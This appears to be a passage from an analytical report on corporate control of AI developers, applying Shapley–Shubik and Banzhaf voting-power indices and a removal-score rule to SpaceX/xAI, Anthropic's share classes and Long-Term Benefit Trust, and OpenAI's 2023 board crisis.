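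When a voter holds less than half the votes, it is harder to see how much power those votes give. In 1964 the board of supervisors of Nassau County, New York, had six members with 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and needed 58 of the 115 to pass a measure. Any two of the three largest members could reach 58, but one of them joined by all the smaller members could reach only 56. So the member with 21 votes, 18% of the total, could never affect an outcome.

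In 1965, the lawyer John Banzhaf used the Nassau board to argue that weighted votes can be a misleading guide to power. His index and one that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954 remain the two standard measures of voting power. Both count the situations in which one holder makes the difference between winning and losing.

#### The Shapley–Shubik index

Imagine that holders join a proposal one at a time until it has enough votes to pass. The holder whose votes take it over the line is pivotal. A holder's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which that holder is pivotal. For n holders, it is

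φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

where the sum runs over every group S that loses without holder i and wins once i joins, and |S| is the number of holders in the group. The factorials count the orders in which the members of S come before i and everyone else comes after.

Suppose a founder has 50% of the votes, an investment fund 30% and an employee trust 20%, and a proposal needs more than half. The three holders can join a coalition supporting it in six different orders.

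| Order of joining | Running total of votes (%) | Pivotal holder |
|---|---|---|
| Founder, fund, trust | 50, 80, 100 | Fund |
| Founder, trust, fund | 50, 70, 100 | Trust |
| Fund, founder, trust | 30, 80, 100 | Founder |
| Fund, trust, founder | 30, 50, 100 | Founder |
| Trust, founder, fund | 20, 70, 100 | Founder |
| Trust, fund, founder | 20, 50, 100 | Founder |

The founder is pivotal in four of the six orders and so has an index of 2/3. The fund and the trust each have an index of 1/6, although the fund has 50% more votes than the trust. With exactly half of the votes, the founder can block any proposal but needs the fund or the trust to pass one. One more share would raise the founder's index to 1.

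#### The Banzhaf index

Banzhaf's method lists every winning group, regardless of the order in which holders join, and counts how often each holder is critical, meaning that the group would lose without that holder. Dividing each holder's count by the total for all holders gives shares that add up to 1.

In the example, the winning groups are founder and fund, founder and trust, and all three together. The founder is critical in every winning group, the fund only in the first, and the trust only in the second. The counts are 3, 1 and 1, so the Banzhaf shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

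The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices are usually similar when there are only a few shareholders, but they can differ sharply when one large shareholder faces thousands of small ones. If the large shareholder has a fraction w of the votes, below one half, its Shapley–Shubik index approaches w / (1 − w) as the other holdings become tiny. A shareholder with 25% of the votes would therefore have an index of about one-third. The same shareholder's Banzhaf index would be close to 1, because thousands of small shareholders voting independently split nearly evenly, so the large shareholder's vote almost always decides the outcome.

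The economist Dennis Leech compared the indices on British companies in 2002 and found that Banzhaf's better matched what researchers already believed about large shareholders' control. But that index still relies on a strong assumption. In a fight over the board, small shareholders follow the same news and often the same advisers, so their votes may not cancel out.

The control profile uses the Shapley–Shubik index for small groups and shows both results where they differ a lot. The choice of index doesn't affect the results for the companies below, because each has either a majority holder or a small group of people with equal votes.

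### From voting power to the effective number of controllers

The index values can now go into the formula for the effective number of controllers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of power. In the three-holder example, the Shapley–Shubik shares give

N = 1 / (4/9 + 1/36 + 1/36) = 1 / (18/36) = 2.

The Banzhaf shares give 25/11, or about 2.3. Using the raw vote shares in the formula instead would give 1 / (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6, which overstates how widely power is spread. With two holders at 50.1% and 49.9%, raw votes would give almost exactly 2, but the correct result is 1.

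Raw vote shares can also make control look more concentrated than it is. Three holders with 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes have equal power, because any two of them make a majority. The effective number of holders is 2.1 when calculated from raw votes but 3 when calculated from voting power.

When a company, trust or partnership casts votes, the calculation should attribute them to the people who decide how it votes. Otherwise a group could reduce its effective number from seven to one by registering a holding company. One person who directs several such entities still counts as one controller.

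Each kind of decision needs its own calculation. The profile starts with the choice of a majority of the directors, because whoever decides that is defined as the controller. It also includes other shareholder votes, such as those on a merger or a new charter, when the people who decide them are not the same people who choose the board majority.

A higher effective number means that power is more evenly spread, but not that decisions are easier to block. Seven equal members have an effective number of 7 whether they decide by simple majority or unanimously, even though one member can block any decision under unanimity and three can be outvoted under simple majority.

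### SpaceX

SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, so control over xAI's Grok models now runs through SpaceX's shareholders. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed nine days before its shares began trading on 12 June, sets out two classes. Class A shares have one vote and Class B shares have ten. Elon Musk, who is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, has 0.849 billion of the 7.464 billion Class A shares and 5.219 billion of the 5.696 billion Class B shares. His share of the votes is

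(10 × 5.219 + 0.849) / (10 × 5.696 + 7.464) = 53.04 / 64.42 = 82.3%.

Musk's share of all the stock is 6.068 / 13.16, or 46.1%, which is 36 points below his share of the votes. This gap is smaller than Zuckerberg's at Meta, even though Musk has many more votes, because ten-vote shares make up 43% of SpaceX's stock, so each one gives less extra voting power.

The filing was preliminary, but the company's later announcements support its figures. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) confirmed a sale of 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, as the June filing had assumed. SpaceX later announced that the banks running the sale had fully exercised their option on another 83 million shares. Without those extra shares, Musk's figure would have been 82.4%.

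Press reports on SpaceX's first public filing, of 20 May, gave different figures for Musk's share of the votes. investingLive (2026) put it at 85.1%, and Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* put it at 85%. Most of the difference arises because investingLive's figure corresponds to Musk holding 93.6% of Class B shares, while the June filing gives 91.6%. Much of the rest comes from the new shares that SpaceX sold to the public.

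Fortune (2026) reported that Musk held 79% of SpaceX's votes and 42% of its equity. These figures probably leave out 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares, which Musk can already vote but will own outright only if SpaceX meets certain conditions. For one billion of them, the conditions include market-value targets and a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. Excluding the restricted shares and the shares sold in the offering gives 78.8% of the votes and 42.5% of the equity, very close to Fortune's figures.

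Musk has all the power in a majority or two-thirds vote under any of these percentages. The choice of percentage would change this result only if a decision needed about four-fifths of the votes. An analyst who wants to know who controls SpaceX can use any of them, but one measuring the gap between votes and ownership has to decide whether to count shares that Musk may never fully own.

#### The Class B right to elect directors

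Besides having ten votes a share, Class B holders alone elect 51% of the directors and can remove them, as long as a single Class B share remains, according to a June 2026 letter to the company from CII (2026), an association of pension funds and other large investors. Musk holds 91.6% of the class, so he decides that vote too. Only Class B holders can vote on removing him from his own posts.

This right makes his control much more durable than the 82.3% alone would. When a Class B holder sells a share, it normally turns into a Class A share, so Class B shrinks as its holders sell. If Musk sold every share he owns outright and kept only the 1.3 billion restricted ones, he would have about 10% of SpaceX's stock and 45% of the general votes. He would also have nearly three-quarters of the remaining Class B shares, so he could still choose most of the board.

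Issuing new Class A shares would do little to reduce his voting power. In its June filing, SpaceX described two deals it might pay for in shares: a purchase of radio spectrum, and an option to buy Cursor, which makes software for programmers. At the offering price, the two deals would take about 0.7 billion Class A shares. Issuing them would cut his share of the votes from 82.3% to 81.4% and his share of the stock from 46.1% to 43.8%.

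SpaceX's effective number of controllers is 1, both for choosing a board majority and for general shareholder votes. It is also a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors, but every member of its audit committee must still be independent.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

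Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company has five classes of stock, which separate voting rights from economic rights much more completely than SpaceX's two classes do.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders, including the founders personally | General matters, one vote a share | Yes |
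| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's October filing, Google and Amazon hold Class N shares. A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its holder sells it to an unrelated buyer. Google and Amazon can own large stakes without voting them, but later owners of those shares may be able to vote.

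The ten-vote formula does not apply to Class F, which consists of a single share with a fixed 50.1% of the votes. If Class A holders have A votes in total, the Class F share has (0.501 / 0.499) × A votes, or about 1.004 for each Class A vote. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, explains that the Class F share's weight adjusts whenever the company issues more Class A shares.

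Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026) reports that the company sold about 1.1 billion new Class A shares at $83 each in its offering. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven founders also sold about 3.4 million shares, and each founder's holding fell from 3.6% or 3.7% of Class A to about 3.2%. The Class F share kept its 50.1% throughout, whereas at SpaceX each new share sold to the public slightly reduces Musk's percentage.

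The founders can also vote their personal Class A shares, which give each of them about 1.6% of the general votes, or 11% for all seven. If they agreed on everything, they would cast about 61% of the votes. The extra 11% adds nothing to their power on a majority vote, since the Class F share is already enough to win.

### Who directs the founders' share

Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to vote the Class F share, and a majority normally decides. Wise (2026) concludes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven can settle a general shareholder vote. Four founders together own about 13% of Class A, and a smaller percentage of the whole company once Class N is included.

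If the seven act independently, each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/7 by symmetry. The squares of these indices sum to 7 × 1/49, or 1/7, so the effective number is 7. Banzhaf's method gives the same shares and also shows how often one vote would matter. If the other six were each as likely to vote yes as no, they would split three against three in 20 of the 64 possible combinations, so a founder would have a 31% chance of deciding the outcome.

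#### When founders vote together

Dario and Daniela Amodei are brother and sister. If they always vote the same way, they act as one player with two votes, and there are six players in all. A proposal needs four votes. The pair is pivotal when exactly two or three of the other founders have already joined, which means when it comes third or fourth in the order. Each of the six places is equally likely, so the pair's index is 2/6, or 1/3. The other five share the remaining 2/3 equally and have 2/15 each. Then

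N = 1 / (1/9 + 5 × 4/225) = 1 / (45/225) = 5.

The Amodeis' joint power rises from 2/7, or 29%, to 33%, and each other person's falls from 14% to 13%. These changes are modest, but the effect grows quickly as the bloc gets larger.

| Founders who always vote together | Power of the bloc | Power of each other founder | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1/7 | 7 |
| Two | 1/3 | 2/15 | 5 |
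| Three | 3/5 | 1/10 | 2.5 |
| Four | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If four of the founders vote as a bloc, the other three have votes but no power, like the smaller members in Nassau County. The effective number would fall from 7 to 1 without any change to the company's charter.

Any assumption about who votes together needs evidence. The strongest evidence would be a written agreement to vote together, or a record of past votes in which the same people stayed together when the group divided. A family tie is weaker evidence, but La Porta and colleagues treated each family as a single holder, and doing the same here gives 5. Working relationships are weaker still. The other five founders work at a company that Dario Amodei runs, which could make them reluctant to oppose him, but each is a billionaire and does not need the salary.

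Agreement alone doesn't prove that there is a bloc. Seven people who judge each proposal separately may still vote unanimously for years, particularly if they chose to found a company together. Unlike members bound to a bloc, each of them could change sides when it mattered. The prediction in the NDTV column discussed earlier, that the founders will stay in step with Amodei, could come true with or without a bloc. Until somebody publishes evidence of a wider alliance, 5 is the most defensible figure. It would be 7 if all seven were fully independent and 1 if any four turned out to vote as a bloc.

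Libnanews reports that some Founder LLC decisions need more than a simple majority. If a proposal needed five votes, a bloc of four could block it but would need one ally to pass it. The bloc's index would be 3/4, the other three founders would have 1/12 each, and the effective number would be about 1.7 instead of 1.

If no majority forms, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A vote, provided there is a quorum. The seven members cannot tie on a yes-or-no question if they all vote, but one abstention makes a tie possible. A tie could pass the decision to the public shareholders, who otherwise have no power over general matters. The calculations above leave this out, so they slightly understate the influence Class A holders could have.

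#### Ben Mann's exclusion

The number seven comes from the filing and would be easy to get wrong from press coverage. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann is not a member of Founder LLC, so he has no say over the Class F share. Mann has worked at the company since its founding in January 2021 and helps lead its experimental products team. Anthropic had called him a co-founder when it opened an office in Singapore twelve days before the filing. A spokesperson said afterwards that the description was still fair and his role had not changed.

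An analyst who counted people described as co-founders would have found eight controllers instead of seven. Seven members need four votes for a majority. Eight would need five and could split four to four, in which case the choice would generally pass to Class A holders. Dina notes that Dario Amodei spoke of seven co-founders as early as 2024, so the exclusion need not reflect a recent falling-out.

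### The Trust's separate decision

The Trust has the right to choose most of Anthropic's board, so the founders' 50.1% of the general shareholder vote lets them fill only the remaining seats. Anthropic and SpaceX both count as controlled companies, but Musk can elect SpaceX's whole board.

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a description of the company shortly before it listed, counts seven board seats, of which the Trust elected four. Dario and Daniela Amodei held the two seats that common shareholders filled, and Yasmin Razavi held one that belonged to investors with preferred shares. One of the Trust's four seats was vacant.

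Until the Trust filled that vacancy, its directors did not have the majority it had a right to. The board had three Trust directors and three others, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. A casting vote works like a second vote, so he was in the same position on the board as the Amodei pair is in Founder LLC. In both cases, one player has two votes, the other five have one each, and a decision needs four votes. His index was 1/3, and each of the other directors had 2/15.

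The Trust should have five trustees when full, according to Financial Express. If each trustee has one vote, a majority decides, and the trustees act independently, the effective number for choosing a board majority is 5, or 4 with four trustees in office. This result is weaker than the founders' number because it depends on an assumption about the Trust's internal voting rule. The trust agreement was not public as of early October, according to loops.

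One of the Trust's board seats is "trickier" than the others, according to thezvi. If someone else shared the choice for that seat, the Trust alone would fill only three of the seven seats and would no longer meet the definition of a controller. According to the same commentary, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, which is a reason to record the result as conditional.

Anthropic therefore needs two entries. The entry for appointing most of the directors is 5 if there are five independent trustees, and the entry for general shareholder votes is also 5 if the Amodeis vote together. These figures describe different people. Adding them to make 10 would be wrong because all ten people never take part in the same decision on equal terms, and averaging them would be wrong because the result would not describe any actual group.

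Some decisions need both groups. Under Delaware law, a merger normally requires the approval of the board and then of the shareholders. If the Trust's directors vote together, they can stop a merger at the board vote, and the founders can stop it at the shareholder vote. Each side then has half of the power, so the effective number of blocs is 2. However, the trustees who appointed these directors have no right to tell them how to vote on a particular deal.

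## Scoring whether anyone can overrule or remove the head

Political scientists use "institutionalisation" to mean the growth of rules that bind whoever holds an office and outlast that person. A chief executive may make a habit of consulting her colleagues before every release, but her successor can drop it. If the company's charter lets those colleagues dismiss the chief executive, and she cannot rewrite the charter, the limit applies to her successors too.

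Voting power predicts whether an attempt to overrule or remove the head would succeed if everyone followed the rules. The institutionalisation score also accounts for who can change the rules and what happened when someone used them.

### Existing measures of limits on leaders

Polity rates "executive constraints" from 1 to 7. Its coders look for accountability groups, meaning bodies that can make a leader answer for decisions. In a democracy this is usually the legislature. Other examples are a ruling party, a council of nobles, the courts and the army. Ratings 1, 3, 5 and 7 have full definitions, and coders use 2, 4 and 6 for cases in between.

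| Rating | Meaning | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited authority | The leader ignores or rewrites the constitution, or dismisses the legislature at will |
| 3 | Slight to moderate limits | The legislature blocks some decrees, or the leader fails to lift a limit on their own term |
| 5 | Substantial limits | The legislature often changes or defeats the leader's proposals, or refuses funds |
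| 7 | Parity or subordination | The legislature or party chooses the leader, who needs its support to stay in office |

Polity's coders go by practice, so a country whose leader ignores the constitution's many limits gets a 1. They also leave out irregular limits, such as the threat of a coup. A mass resignation, the nearest thing a company has to a coup, can force a change at the top, but it does not raise the institutionalisation score because nobody has a right to order one.

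Seven levels would be too many for AI developers. Polity's coders could compare well over a hundred states across two centuries, but there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, and most have never had an open conflict between the head and the people meant to oversee the head. Coders would therefore have little evidence for choosing between a 4 and a 5.

The best-known equivalent in corporate finance is the entrenchment index, which Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell introduced in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (2009). A company gets one point for each of six provisions:

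- a staggered board, where shareholders elect only some of the directors each year, usually a third, so that replacing a majority takes two annual meetings
- limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws
- a supermajority requirement for mergers
- a supermajority requirement for changes to the charter
- a poison pill, which lets the other shareholders buy new shares cheaply once a bidder's stake passes a set level
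- golden parachutes, which pay executives large sums if they lose their jobs after a takeover.

Bebchuk and his co-authors picked these six from 24 provisions that an investor research service tracked. Between 1990 and 2003, companies with more of the six had lower market values relative to their assets and lower share returns, while the other 18 provisions showed no such pattern. The study did not establish that the provisions caused these differences, since managers of weak companies have more reason to protect themselves. Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017) followed companies over a longer period and found no evidence that adopting a staggered board lowered a company's value.

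The entrenchment index is also a poor measure for AI developers because Bebchuk and his co-authors left out companies with two classes of voting shares. They did so because extra votes might protect insiders more than any of the six provisions. That excludes SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet. Even if SpaceX scored 0 on the index, its public shareholders could not remove Elon Musk.

The index also puts the board and the chief executive on one side, with shareholders and bidders on the other. A director whom shareholders cannot easily remove may find it easier to oppose the head, or may be harder to replace after years of deferring to the head. Anthropic plans to adopt a staggered board once its founders' special share is gone. That would add a point to its score, but the score would not show which of these effects would follow.

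### A decision rule for each level

The analyst first reads the documents to find out who can dismiss the head, who can amend the rule that grants this power, who can sue if someone breaks that rule, and which stock-exchange rules the company need not follow. The analyst then checks whether anyone has used the right to dismiss the head and what happened. Finally, the analyst assigns the score by answering four questions in order.

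1. Does any document let a person or body other than the head dismiss the head? If not, the score is 0.
2. Can the head appoint or outvote most of the people who hold this right, or repeal it without the consent of anyone independent? If so, the score is 1.
3. Has anyone used the right against the head's wishes? If not, the score is 2.
4. A year later, was the head still out of office and the right still in place? If so, the score is 3. If the head came back, or took the right away from its holders, the score is 1.

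A defeat counts until the head who won leaves or someone successfully uses the right. Otherwise, a head could clear the record by redrafting the rule that had failed. This carry-over and the one-year period are design choices for the control profile and do not come from Polity.

The same questions apply to a power to reverse a single decision, such as the release of a model, but the rating for that power goes in a note beside the score. The right to dismiss the head determines the score, because a head who is overruled on one decision but cannot be dismissed can usually try again.

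A sole owner who is also the only director scores 0. Liang Wenfeng scores 1 at DeepSeek if he still has most of the votes, since shareholders can replace the management but he decides the outcome of the vote. Demis Hassabis scores 2 at Google DeepMind because Alphabet's chief executive can dismiss him and Hassabis has no control over Alphabet, but nobody is known to have tried to dismiss him. The note on his score would record a 3 for overruling, based on the press report that Google turned down DeepMind's request for more independence.

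No frontier developer has clearly earned a 3 for removal. Hewlett-Packard is an example from outside AI. Its board dismissed Carly Fiorina, its chair and chief executive, in February 2005, and she did not return.

### SpaceX's removal clause

At SpaceX, only a vote of Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. Musk has 91.6% of Class B, so he can't be removed unless he votes for it. Wang and Binnie reported the clause for Reuters before the listing. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told them that it was not common, because the board usually decides whether to dismiss a chief executive, and controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board.

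The difference matters even when one person has most of the votes. Meta's directors could dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, and he could then use his votes to replace them. He would win, but only after a public dispute in which the directors explained why they wanted him gone. SpaceX's directors cannot start such a dispute. Both companies score 1 because the head of each makes the final decision.

Other shareholders cannot repeal the clause while Musk has 82.3% of the general votes. Their remaining option is to sue, and SpaceX has narrowed that too. The *Wall Street Journal*, in an article that Mint republished, reported that the company uses a Texas law under which shareholders need at least 3% of the stock between them to bring certain suits. The law covers derivative suits, in which shareholders sue directors or officers on the company's behalf. SpaceX had about 13.16 billion shares after its offering,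 so the threshold is

0.03 × 13.16 billion = 395 million shares,

worth about $53 billion at the offering price of $135. That is more than three-fifths of all the shares that SpaceX sold in the offering. At Tesla, a shareholder with nine shares sued over Musk's 2018 pay package and persuaded a court to cancel it, although an appeal court later restored the package.

SpaceX's bylaws send disputes to the Texas Business Court or, failing that, mostly to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge. They also waive the right to a jury and bar class actions, in which many small investors combine their claims. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026) suggests that the class-action ban, if courts uphold it, could matter more than the arbitration rule because it applies wherever a case is heard. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University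 of Colorado, told the *Wall Street Journal* that SpaceX was "closing off every possible avenue" for shareholder influence.

Listing rules also normally provide some protection. Nasdaq requires most companies to have a majority of independent directors, and to have independent directors decide executive pay and oversee board nominations. A controlled company may opt out of these requirements. At SpaceX, the exemption has little effect on whether Musk can be removed, because the directors could not remove him anyway, but it could leave fewer directors who are free to object to his decisions.

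Fortune reports that a group of investment officials criticised the planned provisions in a letter before the public filing, which then included every provision they had cited. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Bebchuk and his colleague Kobi Kastiel argued that Musk could sell much of his financial stake and keep control, and that even if he is by far the best person to run SpaceX now, that might change.

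SpaceX defended the arrangement by describing Musk as a driving force behind its growth and innovation. Some of its investors were content with his outsized control because they wanted his financial interests tied to theirs. Musk took a different view of Tesla, saying in July 2025 that he wanted more control there, but not so much that he couldn't be "thrown out if I go crazy".

In practice, Musk has about as much freedom with a score of 1 as he would with a 0. The difference is that the right to remove him belongs to a class of shares, so it could pass to someone else without a change to the charter.

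### xAI's repeal of its public-benefit status

xAI had a legal commitment before it became part of SpaceX. Musk set it up in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, a legal form much like Anthropic's. State records, which CNBC reported in August 2025, show that xAI had given up this status by 9 May 2024. It made no public announcement. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its own charitable mission.

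Nevada law requires a two-thirds shareholder vote to end benefit status. Musk may therefore have needed votes from some of his investors, but no outside body had a say, and no investor is known to have objected. The commitment lasted about 14 months. This resembles a leader rewriting the constitution at will, which Polity's coders treat as part of the evidence for a rating of 1.

Benefit status limits what directors may consider and gives nobody the power to dismiss the head, so xAI's score did not change when it dropped that status. The change does show why the second question in the decision rule covers repeal. The same promise is harder to withdraw at OpenAI, where the Foundation must approve a change of mission and notify California first. At Anthropic, Delaware's default rule would require approval by the board and by a majority of all votes. The founders could supply most of those votes,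 but the board would have to propose the change, and the Trust elects most of the board.

### OpenAI's attempt to remove Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors had the power that SpaceX's directors lack. In November 2023 its board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a commercial subsidiary, so these directors answered to no shareholders.

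- Friday 17 November. The four told Altman on a video call that he was dismissed, and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned that evening. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, learned of the decision shortly before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.
- Saturday 18 November. A senior executive told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with wrongdoing or with the company's financial or safety practices, and put it down to a breakdown in communication. Investors pressed for Altman's return.
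- Sunday 19 November. Altman came to the office to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman.
- Monday 20 November. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.
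- Tuesday 21 November. Late in the evening in San Francisco, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on a new three-member board with Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, while McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left.

Altman and Brockman lost their seats on the board, and Altman accepted an investigation. But he had his job back within five days, so the right to dismiss him scores 1.

#### The reasons and the review

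The board's announcement gave one reason for removing Altman, that he had not been consistently candid with it, but no examples. Toner gave some in a May 2024 podcast interview, saying that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors. In it, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other.

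The law firm WilmerHale conducted the investigation for the new board, and OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. The lawyers found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the company's finances. They also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Altman then rejoined the board.

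#### Did formal control fail, or did the board misuse it?

One reading of these events is that formal control never gave OpenAI's board much real power. The company depended on its staff's skills and Microsoft's computing power, and both could go elsewhere. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes the reinstatement to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held valuable equity. Many of those employees were about to sell some of their equity in a deal that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. On this reading, a better explanation from the board would have changed little.

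Another reading is that the right was sound but the directors handled it badly. They had no permanent successor ready, they changed interim chiefs within three days, and one of the four changed sides. The employees complained in their letter that the board had never provided written evidence for its allegations. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced. A board that had published its case and chosen a successor the staff respected might have kept enough of them to survive.

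The two readings differ on what should have happened once Toner and Sutskever gave detailed accounts. If the missing explanation was decisive, support for Altman should have weakened, but no comparable revolt against him followed. This is a weak test because a new board had already backed him and some of his critics had left the company.

Toner's interview also suggests why the two readings are hard to separate. She said the directors kept their plan secret because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine them if he had suspected it. Preparing investors, senior staff and a successor would have meant telling people who might warn him, so the board's poor preparation was partly a result of his actual control. The evidence is consistent with the board having a right to remove Altman that could have held under more favourable conditions, but that his position made very difficult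 to use well.

Both readings give the same score because both end with Altman back in office, but they lead to different predictions about the next attempt. New directors with the same rights would probably lose again if pressure from staff and investors was decisive, but they could win if preparation was.

Under the carry-over rule, OpenAI still scores 1 in late 2026 because Altman is still its head. Someone could reasonably object that the October 2025 restructuring replaced the old right with a new one, held by a mostly different board, with two attorneys general watching. On that view, the score is 2. In the note, the Foundation's safety committee scores 2 for its power to halt a release. The committee's two requests for a delay met no resistance, so they did not test what would happen if Altman refused.

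### The Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic

Around Thanksgiving 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether what had happened at OpenAI could happen at Anthropic too. According to TIME, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. His answer could mean either that a decision by Anthropic's overseers would hold, or that they were unlikely to make one that shocked investors.

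Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that public benefit status does not make directors accountable to anyone besides shareholders. The company says it created the Trust to make directors accountable to others as well, through trustees with no financial interest in the outcome.

The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. They exercise power by choosing directors, as NDTV Profit explains. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports from the filing that they also have no authority over daily management or strategy. To get a new chief executive, the trustees would need enough directors to agree, or would have to replace directors until enough did.

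#### The seventh director

Getting a majority of directors is harder than it sounds. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three of the seven directors and shareholders elect another three, with the founders holding most of the shareholder votes. The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. HeadTopics is an aggregator that partly uses AI to rewrite news stories, and it rounds the founders' 50.1% to 51%, so an analyst should grade this as reported and check it against the charter. The account is consistent with thezvi's remark about a "trickier" seat.

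Anthropic counts as a controlled company because the Trust elects most of the board. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic uses the controlled-company exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the nominating committee. The Trust's power over the board therefore legally allows a founder to help choose who fills the seat that would give the Trust its majority.

If the Trust's three directors voted to dismiss Dario Amodei and the shareholders' three voted to keep him, the seventh director would decide. If that seat were empty, the vote would tie, and Amodei could keep his job if he still had the casting vote he held before the listing and could use it on his own dismissal.

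#### Appointments and vacancies

The Trust has often been slow to use its rights. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation once entitled it to a board majority from 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. TIME reported that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in the year to spring 2024. Yet directors from the Trust became a majority only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "kinda" when he checked whether the Trust elects a majority.

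The trustees have also changed quickly. Anthropic chose the first five in 2023, and trustees have since elected their own successors for one-year terms. Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano left within a year, and by October 2026 only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained from the original group. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists three other trustees in office: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former central banker who joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who joined in October. The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar whose appointment Anthropic had announced earlier in the year, was no longer listed.

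Because of this turnover, half of the trustees in office had less than six months' experience overseeing a chief executive who had run the company since 2021. The turnover doesn't show that anyone pushed trustees out. The vacancies matter more, because an unfilled board seat affects a vote the same way whether it results from pressure, caution or a slow search.

#### Who can amend the Trust's powers

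The Trust's original design let shareholders overrule the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to amend the Trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders, or with the directors until the Trust gained the right to elect most of them. As a failsafe, a supermajority of shareholders could also amend it without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would grow over time. The certificate of incorporation also required three-quarters of the board to approve any change to the Trust's powers in that document. On a board of five, that meant four votes, so two directors elected by the Trust could have blocked a change.

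The listing changed who could use the override. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked shareholders to approve the founders' special share before the listing. Anthropic also created Class E, which lets employees vote on certain protections. thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can now overrule the Trust, and adds that employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

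To do this, Dario Amodei would need the support of at least three of the other six founders, and then of the employees. But the employees work for him, and OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive in 2023. If Anthropic's staff did the same, the founders would have a formal right to apply the kind of pressure that OpenAI's staff could apply only by threatening to leave.

Unlike the Trust's share, the founders' share has an expiry date. Lichtenberg reports that it ends once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) says it ends about three years after the number falls below three. The difference affects how long the founders could keep overruling the trustees, so an analyst should take the period from the charter.

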